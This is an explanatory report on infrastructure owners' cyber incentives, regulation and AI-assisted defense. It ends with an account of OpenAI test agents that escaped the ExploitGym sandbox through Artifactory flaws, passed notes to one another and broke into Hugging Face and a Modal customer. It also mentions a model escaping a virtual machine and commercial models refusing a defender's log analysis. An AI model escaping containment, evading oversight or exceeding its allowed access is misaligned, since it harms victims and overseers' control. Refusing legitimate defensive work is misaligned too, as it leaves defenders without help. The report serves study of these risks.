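For years, weakly protected organizations benefited from a shortage of attackers. Herley (2016) pointed out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that two billion internet users could not each face a determined criminal, because there were far fewer criminals than users. An attacker who wants money has to earn more on average than the attacks cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into cash. Herley argued that if attacks cost nothing, attackers would hit every target continuously. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This might occasionally work, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than the accounts were worth.

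AI reduces the cost of attacking targets individually. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that attackers have rarely targeted software with very few users because developing an attack costs too much for so few victims. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argued that organizations with old software and few security staff had been partly sensible to bet that nobody would bother to attack them, but that AI would soon make this a bad bet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also projects more attacks overall, because existing attackers can launch more and AI may encourage new attackers. A rogue AI running on stolen computers might not need to profit from its attacks.

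More attacks should lead some owners to spend more. If p doubles to 0.4 in the two-company example, the limits rise to 40 and 36, and both companies will pay 25. But owners have to notice the greater risk soon enough to act. According to Murphy and Stone, companies tend to increase their security spending sharply after an attack on them succeeds. That is a reasonable way to learn from occasional burglaries, but it works badly if the first attack hits thousands of owners in the same week.

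An attacker that can attack every target has no need to choose among them, so owners also lose one of the usual motives for protection, which is to be safer than their neighbors. A visible burglar alarm, for example, sends the burglar to another house, which gives the neighbors a reason to buy alarms as well. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) found that owners can even spend too much when an attacker picks the single best target and the owners share little information, because each tries to look like a harder target than the others. When the attack falls at random, they always spend too little. Chan and colleagues likewise allowed their attacker only one attack at a time, partly because unlimited attacks would have given it an "unrealistic amount of power".

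Simultaneous attacks also widen the gap between private and public losses. Kunreuther and Heal assumed that several failures were no worse than one, which was reasonable for a terrorist attack on an airline but is a poor assumption for waterworks, because a town whose plant fails can borrow a crew, a pump or a tanker of water from the next town. If both plants fail, each town takes longer to recover, and neither will have considered the other's delay when setting its security budget.

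### What owners do voluntarily

The limited evidence suggests that owners mostly follow their own interests. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2011 study by James Hayes and Charles Ebinger, which found that companies' own costs and benefits were the most important factor in their spending on protection, and that concern for society mattered less.

Peter May and Chris Koski's 2013 study found the most active cooperation in sectors with strong trade associations and a specific threat to each member company. Cooperation should come more easily there, because a company needs less persuading when it may suffer the loss itself. But often no single company bears the losses from the risks that matter most to the public, such as an outage that spreads across a region.

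Many businesses do not take even cheap precautions. A UK government survey cited by Murphy and Stone found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Only 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. These figures cover businesses in general, and large power companies probably do better.

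In a 2019 review, the OECD concluded that voluntary partnerships did not necessarily give owners enough incentive to invest as much as resilience required. It warned that some companies might benefit from a safer system without sharing their own information. Most developed countries have added binding rules in some sectors, usually where a failure could be catastrophic, as with nuclear plants, gas pipelines and airliners.

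No one has reliably measured how much voluntary programs add to what owners would have spent anyway. GAO told Congress in 2014 that the Department of Homeland Security did not systematically record why companies accepted or declined its security surveys, or whether they made improvements afterwards. The department agreed to fix this, but five years later GAO had not verified its progress, according to the Congressional Research Service. The service called rigorous studies "scarce" in 2019 and again in 2026. The case that owners underspend therefore rests more on economic reasoning and a few surveys than on measured results.

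### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the line that carried nearly half of the East Coast's fuel after ransomware locked its business computers. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, later told the Senate that the hackers had used the password to an old remote-access account without two-factor authentication. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The attack disrupted the region's retail gasoline supplies for nearly a week, so drivers and other businesses bore much of the harm.

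Colonial left the unused account open because it had overlooked it, so externalities alone do not explain what went wrong. Closing such an account costs almost nothing, and Colonial would have gained from doing it even if it cared nothing for drivers. Hämmerli and Renda describe a related problem called rational ignorance, in which an owner sensibly stops looking before finding every weakness because a full search would cost too much. Rules can help by specifying which weaknesses owners should look for.

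Within weeks of the attack, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) replaced its voluntary approach with binding orders. Pipeline companies had to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and send the government the results of risk assessments. Another order in July required specific technical measures. Companies complained that some of these measures did not suit pipeline equipment, and in 2022 TSA rewrote the order to set required results and let companies choose how to achieve them.

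Congress has also let a binding program lapse. In July 2023, CISA lost its authority to enforce rules meant to stop terrorists from obtaining dangerous chemicals. The House had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but the Senate did not take it up. CISA could then only encourage chemical plants to keep their existing security and offer them advice. Owners' duties therefore depend partly on recent disasters and partly on whether Congress renews programs before they expire.

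### Changing the sums

Mandatory standards take away the option of doing nothing. In the example where protection costs 25, a rule that both companies obey saves each of them 3, and outsiders gain as well. To make protection worthwhile whatever the neighbor does, the penalty for ignoring the rule must exceed 7, the difference between 25 and 18. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine must exceed 70.

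The European Union has gone further than the United States in requiring owners to protect their infrastructure. In November 2006 the shutdown of a single high-voltage line in Germany led to power cuts for ten million customers, some as far away as Morocco, which showed why national rules might not be enough. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive, adopted in 2022, covers mainly medium-sized and large organizations in 18 sectors, including energy, water and cloud computing. They must take measures such as keeping backups, training staff and checking the security of suppliers. For the most important organizations, member states must set the maximum fine at no less than €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Critical Entities Resilience directive, adopted at the same time, covers other dangers, such as sabotage and floods. Governments had until July 2026 to identify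 the organizations it covers, which must then assess their risks and prepare to withstand and recover from a disruption.

A regulator may set the wrong standard, because it rarely knows the values of c, p and q. If protection cost 30, a rule would make each company spend 30 to avoid an expected loss of 28, which makes sense only if outsiders gain enough. Companies may also satisfy the inspector without becoming much safer. Rules can take a long time to become law, too. EU countries were supposed to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27 for failing to do so fully.

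**Liability** makes a careless company pay for the harm it passes on. In the example, a company that does nothing could then lose up to 30, which is its own expected loss of 20 plus the 10 it inflicts on a protected neighbor. It would rather pay 25 for protection. Regulators don't have to work out the right precautions in advance, because each company has a reason to find them itself.

One obstacle to holding owners liable is proving who caused what. Investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag held the bomb that destroyed Pan Am 103. When one failure sets off others across several companies, Hämmerli and Renda consider the assessment of liability "almost prohibitive in some circumstances". Courts have also hesitated to make utilities pay for everything that follows from a failure. In 1928 New York's highest court held that a water company owed nothing to the owner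 of a warehouse that burned after the company failed to supply enough water to the hydrants. A small utility could not pay for a regional disaster anyway, so the threat of a huge judgment would influence it no more than the threat of bankruptcy.

Insurers can reward protection with lower premiums. But if each company has its own insurer, the insurers face the same problem as the companies. When one company is unprotected, the other's insurer saves only 18 in expected claims if its customer adds protection, so it will not offer a discount of 19. A single insurer covering both companies would save 56 if both protected themselves, so it could require protection and lower each premium by more than protection costs.

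Real insurers compete and struggle to price rare attacks because they have little data on them. Customers with good coverage may become careless. Damage by a rogue AI to thousands of owners at once would be particularly hard to insure, because insurers rely on most customers not claiming in the same year. Some policies also exclude the largest attacks. Since 2023 the Lloyd's market in London has required specialist cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The wording of each policy would determine whether insurers paid for similar damage by an AI that no state controlled.

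**Subsidies** reduce c directly. A grant of just over 7 to each company would make protection worthwhile at a price of 25, even with an unprotected neighbor. When protection costs 19, the government needs to pay only one company slightly more than 1, because the other will then protect itself without a subsidy. A fine of the same size has the same effect and costs taxpayers nothing if everyone complies, but the owner must pay the full price of protection. The main objection to subsidies is that some of the money will go to owners who would have bought protection anyway. A one-time grant may also pay for a firewall but not for someone to maintain it.

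Free public services, such as CISA's network scans, help most with rational ignorance, because they find weaknesses that owners might never have looked for. Owners still have to pay for repairs, and governments can withdraw the services, as CISA did with six types of assessment in August 2026. Generous public help can also discourage private effort. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by the economists Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz showing that people tend to spend less on fire safety when the government spends more on it.

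The strongest case is for holding large owners to binding minimum standards while leaving them some freedom over methods. Such standards cover neighboring owners who would otherwise wait for each other to act, and they do not require a court to trace an attack through several networks afterward. Liability and insurance can add pressure on companies with enough money to lose.

### What small utilities can afford

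Braham does not have that much money. If an extra employee cost $85,000 a year, each of the city's 1,700 residents would pay $50, compared with less than 10 cents each in a city of a million. The same residents would pay for a fine, which would leave the city with even less to spend on security.

Lawmakers often deal with this by exempting small organizations. A 2018 US law requires drinking water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and write emergency plans. Braham's system is too small to be covered. NIS2 generally exempts organizations with fewer than 50 employees and modest revenue, though it still covers some that provide critical services. These exemptions save small owners money, but they leave unprotected the owners that have relied most on being too small to be a target.

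Attempts to extend the rules have met resistance. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, two water industry associations joined them, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. The opponents argued that the EPA had exceeded its legal authority, and they were also concerned about the cost, especially for small systems.

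Small utilities can still afford the cheapest measures, such as changing a default password or turning a controller's key switch. For the rest, they need outside money or a way to share the cost. Ten towns could jointly employ one security specialist, although that person could be at only one plant at a time during an attack. In November 2025 the House passed a bill to extend federal cybersecurity grants for state and local governments through 2035 and let the grants cover the control systems that run pumps and valves. Some AI companies also offer free security help.

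Governments can also put the duty on suppliers. A manufacturer can build a controller that will not run until someone replaces its default password, and spread the cost over every customer. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Such rules will take years to help most waterworks, because utilities keep their controllers for a decade or more.

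## Can owners harden and recover without autonomous AI?

Owners can guard and restore their plants without autonomous AI, but they already benefit from AI agents that other organizations run. Software makers, AI companies and security firms use agents to search for flaws in code that power companies and waterworks depend on. Without those agents, many flaws would remain for an attacker's agents to find first. Agents are much harder to justify on live systems, where people and fixed rules can do most of the work and an agent's mistake could stop a pump.

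| Task | Who or what does it today | What owners would lose without agents |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Agents, engineers and fixed-rule testing tools | Weeks of work per project, and flaws that attackers may find first |
| Writing patches | Agents draft many of them; people approve them | Some speed, though human review already sets the pace |
| Testing and installing patches | Automatic updates for office computers; engineers for industrial equipment | Hours or days in which the flaw stays open |
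| Separating networks | Engineers design the barriers; firewalls apply fixed rules | Some convenience, little security |
| Spotting intruders | Fixed rules and predictive software raise alarms; analysts check them | Fast investigation of each alarm |
| Isolating machines | Automatic rules for office computers; mostly people for control systems | Minutes, and the ability to improvise |
| Restoring service | People, with backups and scripts | Labor, and perhaps days |

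### Finding flaws and writing patches

Software testers have used automatic tools for decades. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. It follows fixed rules, so an engineer has to decide which parts of the program to test and work out whether a crash is dangerous. An AI agent can do the engineer's work too. It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, writes an input to trigger it, runs the program, and revises the guess if nothing happens.

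DARPA tested how well such systems work without people in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code. The systems earned points for finding a flaw, proving that it existed and patching it correctly. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), a New York security firm whose system came second.

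DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Teams submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted and wrote patches for 11 of them, all in Java programs. They wrote no patches for the six real flaws in C, a language that manufacturers commonly use for industrial controllers.

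DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the widely quoted cost of $152 per task is the average for any scored success, which could be just a proof that a flaw existed rather than a patch. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched, though that includes seven teams doing the same work in parallel. Flaws planted for a contest may also be easier to find than ones that have survived years of review. But the finalists' systems kept working on real software after the contest and had found 83 more flaws by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

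By then, newer models were finding flaws much faster than people could fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave Microsoft, Apple, the Linux Foundation and other partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the public (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in roughly a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

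Anthropic also searched open-source programs itself and sent the results to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. By November 2, 2026, its public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws, many without outside review, to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. The published findings include a serious flaw in open62541, a software library that industrial machines use to exchange data.

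Maintainers also spend time on reports that turn out to be less urgent than they look. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings in an earlier version of Anthropic's records. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that high. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells help with ranking flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own data.

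OpenAI and Trail of Bits set up Patch the Planet in June 2026 partly to deal with this backlog. Agents search a project's code, build tests and help draft patches. Engineers at Trail of Bits check every finding before a maintainer sees it, and maintainers decide which patches to use. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes one case in which engineers gave a model the goal of building a fuzzing system. The model chose which parts of the program to test, dropped weak leads and finished in less than a day. Trail of Bits estimated that the work would normally take people at least several weeks.

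Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of findings and 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in the first week. Even with engineers assigned to write patches, repairs have fallen behind discoveries. A later tally in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* lists 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. Maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, and two-thirds still had no patch.

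A timely repair can stop skilled attackers. OpenAI's model found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six entries registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into the browser at the event.

Defenders could replace these agents with non-agentic AI. A model could read each file once and list suspicious lines for engineers to test. This would take longer, but patches might not arrive much later, because people checking the results are already the bottleneck. Defenders would also find fewer flaws, which is a more serious loss because attackers can run agents on the same public code and could find the flaws that defenders missed and left unpatched.

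### Getting a patch into a working plant

A patch protects a plant only after somebody installs it. Anthropic's count of 629 patched flaws covers fixes that maintainers have released, whether or not users have installed them. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

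Releasing a patch also lets attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI makes that comparison faster, so an owner who delays installing the patch may be in more danger after the release than before. Owners also have more patches to deal with. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the Linux team had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month in the core of the operating system, which runs many servers and industrial devices (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

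Most office computers install updates automatically, following a fixed rule that needs no AI. At a plant, an engineer may have to wait until the manufacturer has certified the patch and the equipment can be stopped. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) that writing patches is easier than making sure they work and installing them on fragile, understaffed systems that must run continuously.

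Rushing a patch can cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. The director of national intelligence attributed a National Security Agency outage in November 2026 to the rush to patch flaws found by AI (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, 2026). Several large companies also had outages that week, but officials and the companies saw no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack.

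A faulty update can do damage on a much larger scale. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective file meant to help its software recognize attacks. The file went to customers everywhere at nearly the same time and crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines canceled flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

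A staged update limits such damage without an agent. An owner with 1,000 computers can install the patch on ten, wait an hour, and continue only if all ten still work. The other 990 stay exposed for that hour, but a bad patch cannot take down the whole company. Non-agentic AI can help by matching new patches to the owner's equipment and predicting which flaws an attacker could reach from the internet. An engineer who has time for only three patches during the next maintenance shutdown can then choose the three that matter most.

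Some controllers will never get a patch because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or gone out of business. The owner can put a firewall in front of such a controller and block the kind of message that exploits the flaw. This leaves the flaw in place but keeps outsiders from reaching it. It fails if an intruder is already behind the firewall, or if the plant needs the same kind of message for normal operation.

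### Keeping intruders away from the equipment

Separating networks is the task that least needs autonomy. Engineers decide which machines must communicate with each other, and firewalls block everything else. For the most important equipment, an owner can use a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A power company can then monitor a turbine's temperature from its office, but nobody on the office network, including a hacker, can send the turbine a command through that link. An AI model might check the design for forgotten connections, such as a modem that a contractor installed years ago.

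Physical separation works against even skilled attackers, but people often find ways around it. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's uranium centrifuges on USB drives, even though their control network was not connected to the internet. Somebody has to carry updates into a separated plant, and a rogue AI that had infected a contractor's laptop could get in with them. The owner therefore still has to watch for intruders inside the network.

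Detection tools mostly use fixed rules and predictive models, which raise an alarm when something looks wrong. Suppose a monitor at a waterworks checks 10,000 commands a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand. The operator gets ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, compared with perhaps one real alarm a year. At five minutes each, checking them takes 50 minutes a day, which is a lot for a plant with two employees. Stopping the pumps automatically at every alarm would be much worse, because it would interrupt the water supply ten times a day.

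An agent could investigate all ten alarms within minutes, which is the best argument for using one here. It might look up who was on shift, compare the command with the maintenance schedule, and check whether the same account had logged in from abroad. An agent that can only read records and report to the operator cannot stop a pump by mistake, but it could still give the operator a wrong answer, for instance if an intruder had altered the records.

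Once an intruder is inside, the owner must isolate the affected machines. Many security products already disconnect an infected office computer from the network automatically when its risk score passes a set limit. The owner can tolerate mistakes here because losing one laptop for an hour does little harm. In control systems, people usually decide whether to disconnect a machine, because disconnecting the wrong one could flood a street or black out a town.

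Infrastructure already relies on fixed rules that act faster than any person. A protective relay on a power line can detect a short circuit and signal a breaker to open in about a tenth of a second. An owner could prepare a similar rule for a suspected cyberattack that rejects new commands from the network, keeps the pump running at its last safe setting, and calls an operator. A false alarm would disrupt the town much less than stopping the pump would, so the owner could let the rule act on its own.

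Attackers can also exploit such rules. Someone who learns what triggers the disconnection could trigger it every night until the tired staff turn the rule off. An agent, unlike a fixed rule, might notice the pattern and change its response. Attackers may also target the protective equipment. In 2017 hackers broke into safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia after staff had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows reprogramming.

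### Restoring service by hand

People have already rebuilt large networks without AI agents. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which the United States and other governments blamed on the Russian military, spread through the Danish shipping company Maersk within hours. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days while workers handled much of the shipping by hand. The company lost most copies of the data that controlled access to its network, but one survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the server offline before the malware reached it.

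Maersk's experience suggests that owners can recover separately and without autonomous tools, provided they keep a clean copy out of the attacker's reach. But Maersk could afford to fly staff around the world and hire outside experts, and it still estimated its losses at up to $300 million. A ten-day water outage would also be much harder to bear than slow shipping for the same period.

Scripts already do much of the repetitive work, such as copying the same approved software onto hundreds of machines. Non-agentic AI can compare a backup with earlier versions and flag changes that nobody approved. An agent could also diagnose each machine that fails to restart, which would save the most time when thousands fail in different ways. But the agent would need administrator passwords for the whole network at a time when the owner is least sure who else has them.

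### Would good practice be enough?

The best evidence for ordinary measures comes from the NCSC. In November 2026 the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It concluded that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. The agents found familiar mistakes, such as a forgotten password or key, in minutes instead of years. They were also noisy on the network, which made them easy to detect.

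A set of incidents over the summer is closer to the case of a rogue AI. During security tests, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Even some of the most capable models apparently took easy routes when they were available. Closing those routes would have stopped them or forced them to try something harder.

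The NCSC's finding covers only the attacks it has seen, not any that were quiet enough to escape notice. Most of the attacks it described used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, together with publicly available hacking software. The agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Good practice is also less common than one might infer from the finding, and owners will still have reasons to underinvest even though the advice is sound.

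A week later the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built for hacking tests, although the institute had not planted any flaw for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The agency told organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. An owner can reduce exposure with a firewall, but patching within hours is unrealistic for a plant that can stop its equipment only twice a year.

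Owners can rely less on patches against an attacker that finds new flaws itself, because they cannot install a patch that does not exist. Separation, spare capacity and manual control are more dependable against such an attacker. A data diode blocks commands whether the attacker uses an old flaw or a new one, and an operator can turn a hand valve without knowing how the attacker got in. Anthropic's advice to network defenders similarly recommends controls that work without "depending on any single patch landing in time". Separation also slows an attack, which gives owners more time and makes them less dependent on fast decisions.

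Speed remains the hardest problem for owners who cannot disconnect, such as a grid operator that needs constant data from power plants or a cloud company that sells connections to the internet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reported the NCSC's view that attackers with AI could already cut reconnaissance and the search for flaws from weeks to minutes. If an intruder can move from an office computer to a control room in 10 minutes, an analyst who takes 20 minutes to approve a response will be too late. The owner then needs either a preset rule that triggers a response immediately or an AI system that can choose one as fast as the attacker moves.

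Even such owners cannot yet depend on agents. David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that ideas for autonomous defense were not mature enough to rely on. If a defender's agent crashes a server, the defender has caused an outage, whereas an attacker would lose very little from the same error. New Business reported that the NCSC and its foreign partners have advised organizations to start small and give agents only low-risk tasks.

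The UK government nevertheless expects to need agents later. Its planned Cyber Shield would use them to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and to defend against attacks in real time. Individual organizations would control their own agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. If the plan succeeds, UK infrastructure owners would run agents with the state's encouragement.

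### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has proposed a way to build very capable AI without agency. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that agents trained to achieve goals might learn to deceive people or resist being switched off. It describes an alternative called "Scientist AI", which would try to understand the world without trying to change it. This is the strongest version of the idea that defenders can do without agents, because it does not require them to accept less capable AI.

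The system would have a world model that generates theories that could explain the available data, and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would combine the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by how well it fits the evidence, so that an unlikely but dangerous explanation still affects the answer.

Suppose the program on a pump controller changed overnight, and there is a 90 percent chance that a technician updated it and a 10 percent chance that an intruder did. Leaving the pump running has a 1 percent chance of causing damage if the technician made the change and a 60 percent chance if an intruder did. The combined risk is 0.9 × 1 percent plus 0.1 × 60 percent, or about 7 percent. A system that considered only the most likely explanation would report 1 percent, and the operator might not respond.

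The system was proposed mainly for speeding up scientific research, helping to develop safer AI, and acting as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. An infrastructure owner could apply the same check to human decisions, such as an engineer's plan to install a patch or restart a turbine. An intruder who took over the system could give the owner wrong answers but could not use it to operate the pumps.

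One objection is that a predictor can become part of an agent without being changed. For example, a simple program could query the predictor every second about which of 50 possible actions would best protect the plant, then carry out the top answer. The predictor would still only make predictions and the program would only follow a fixed rule, but together they would pursue a goal by choosing each action in light of earlier results, as an agent does. The combination could therefore make the same mistakes as an agent and put the plant at the same risk, even though the predictor alone is not an agent.

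Owners under attack would be tempted to build systems that act without human approval, because approving each answer takes time. An operator who has approved 200 correct recommendations will also probably not study the next one closely. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the writer Gwern Branwen, argues more broadly that systems able to act would outcompete those that only advise, partly because people are slow.

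The objection is weaker against a predictor that can trigger only one prepared action. For example, if the estimated chance of an intrusion passes 90 percent, the controller could stop accepting commands from the network until an operator arrives. Engineers can test that action in every state the plant is likely to be in. They could not test every sequence if predictions could trigger any of 50 actions, one after another, because five steps would allow more than 300 million sequences. Owners could therefore keep much of the safety of non-agentic AI by limiting what its predictions can trigger, though they would give up the ability to respond to an attack that nobody had planned for.

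Owners cannot count on Scientist AI to protect infrastructure soon, because the 2025 paper set out a research program rather than a finished system. Even a perfect reasoner would depend on its data, and an intruder who falsified the sensor readings could make an attack look like normal operation. Scientist AI also could not fully replace the agents that search for flaws, since they succeed by running a program, seeing what happens and choosing the next test. It could suggest the tests, but people or another program would have to run them.

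### Using agents on copies instead of live systems

An owner can get much of the benefit of agents by using them before an attack, on a copy of the system. A water utility could ask a security firm to build a model of its control network, with the same software and settings but no connection to real pumps. An agent could attack the copy for a week, and engineers could then fix the flaws it found. If the agent crashed a controller, nobody would lose water. People would also have time to examine its work, because a proposed patch does not change while they review it.

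An agent can find flaws on a copy of a system without controlling real equipment, but on a live system it needs working passwords and permission to change equipment. Its actions there may be impossible to undo, since closing a valve too fast can burst a pipe. An intruder can also try to steer the agent by hiding instructions in data it reads, such as an error log. The DARPA-funded project that is training agents to defend water systems in real time will have to deal with all these dangers.

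The copy has to be isolated as carefully as the plant. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer that developers often use to contain agents. It escaped three times, the last time by finding and combining three previously unknown flaws on its own. The copy should therefore run on separate hardware, with no route to the internet or the plant and no passwords that work anywhere else. Few small utilities could set that up themselves, but a manufacturer could test its controller on behalf of every plant that uses it.

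Engineers also need to check fixes before moving them from the copy to the plant. An agent may fix one flaw and break something else, and Trail of Bits has published tools to look for such side effects. A compromised agent could also put a deliberate weakness in a patch. Tests on a copy will miss some problems, because a copy of a 20-year-old waterworks rarely matches every worn valve and undocumented repair. An engineer would still have to install the patch on one pump first, with someone standing by to run the pump by hand.

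## Who responded when OpenAI's test agents escaped in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face removed them from its systems without knowing whose they were. OpenAI shut them down about a week later, after an alarm about a different break-in led it to discover that the agents were its own. The police received a report, the White House followed events, and CISA later issued a notice about two software flaws, but private companies did nearly all the work.

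### Warnings before the attack

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to find the limit of their abilities. The agents had no direct internet connection. They could only fetch software packages through an internal service running a program called Artifactory, and they escaped by exploiting flaws in that service.

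OpenAI's technical report of August 26 describes agents in earlier training runs that left notes for one another in Artifactory in May. By May 26 some had used it to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed at around that time. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym, but the on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

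OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point, and some of its staff had seen good reasons to do so. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize at the time how much the agents were communicating.

The timeline below combines the two companies' accounts with press reports of what officials did.

| Date (2026) | Victim: Hugging Face | Developer: OpenAI | Other service providers | State |
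|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | | A team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | | |
| June 27 | | Staff trace an alarm to ExploitGym and let the test continue | | |
| July 5–7 | | Takes Artifactory offline, revokes credentials, then resumes testing | JFrog learns of the flaw | |
| July 8–10 | | Does not notice that agents have reached the internet again | Agents take over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company, and use a leaked login at another service | |
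| July 11–13 | Detects the intrusion and cuts off the agents on July 13 | | | |
| July 16 | Announces the attack | | | Law enforcement has Hugging Face's report |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is safe | | |
| July 19 | | Receives an alarm and begins stopping the tests | | |
| July 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced stolen credentials | Contacts Hugging Face and recognizes its own agents | | |
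| July 21 | | Publicly identifies its models as the source | | |
| July 23–25 | | Shuts down the experimental model behind most of the attack | | White House official confirms that the president's technology adviser is monitoring events |
| July 28 | Has published a detailed timeline | Discloses that agents used four accounts on other services | Modal confirms the attack on its customer | |
| July 31 | | | | Two House members request a briefing |
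| August 26–28 | | Publishes its technical report | | CISA lists two flaws that the agents exploited |

### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says the company spotted the attack using language models that sort its security alerts. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. They also used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, which took hours instead of the usual days.

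The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyze the log because it was full of real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A private victim therefore found agents useful in its defense, although it used them to read records and not to operate equipment.

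Accounts differ on how quickly Hugging Face reacted. The company wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection on Saturday. Perhaps an alarm went off over the weekend and nobody acted on it until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

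In a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face reports that while stopping the intrusion it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside server they were using as a base. The server belonged to the hijacked application at Modal. Retrieving the logs was ordinary cooperation if Modal or its customer agreed, but if neither did, it came close to the hacking back that US law forbids.

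### Larger than it first appeared

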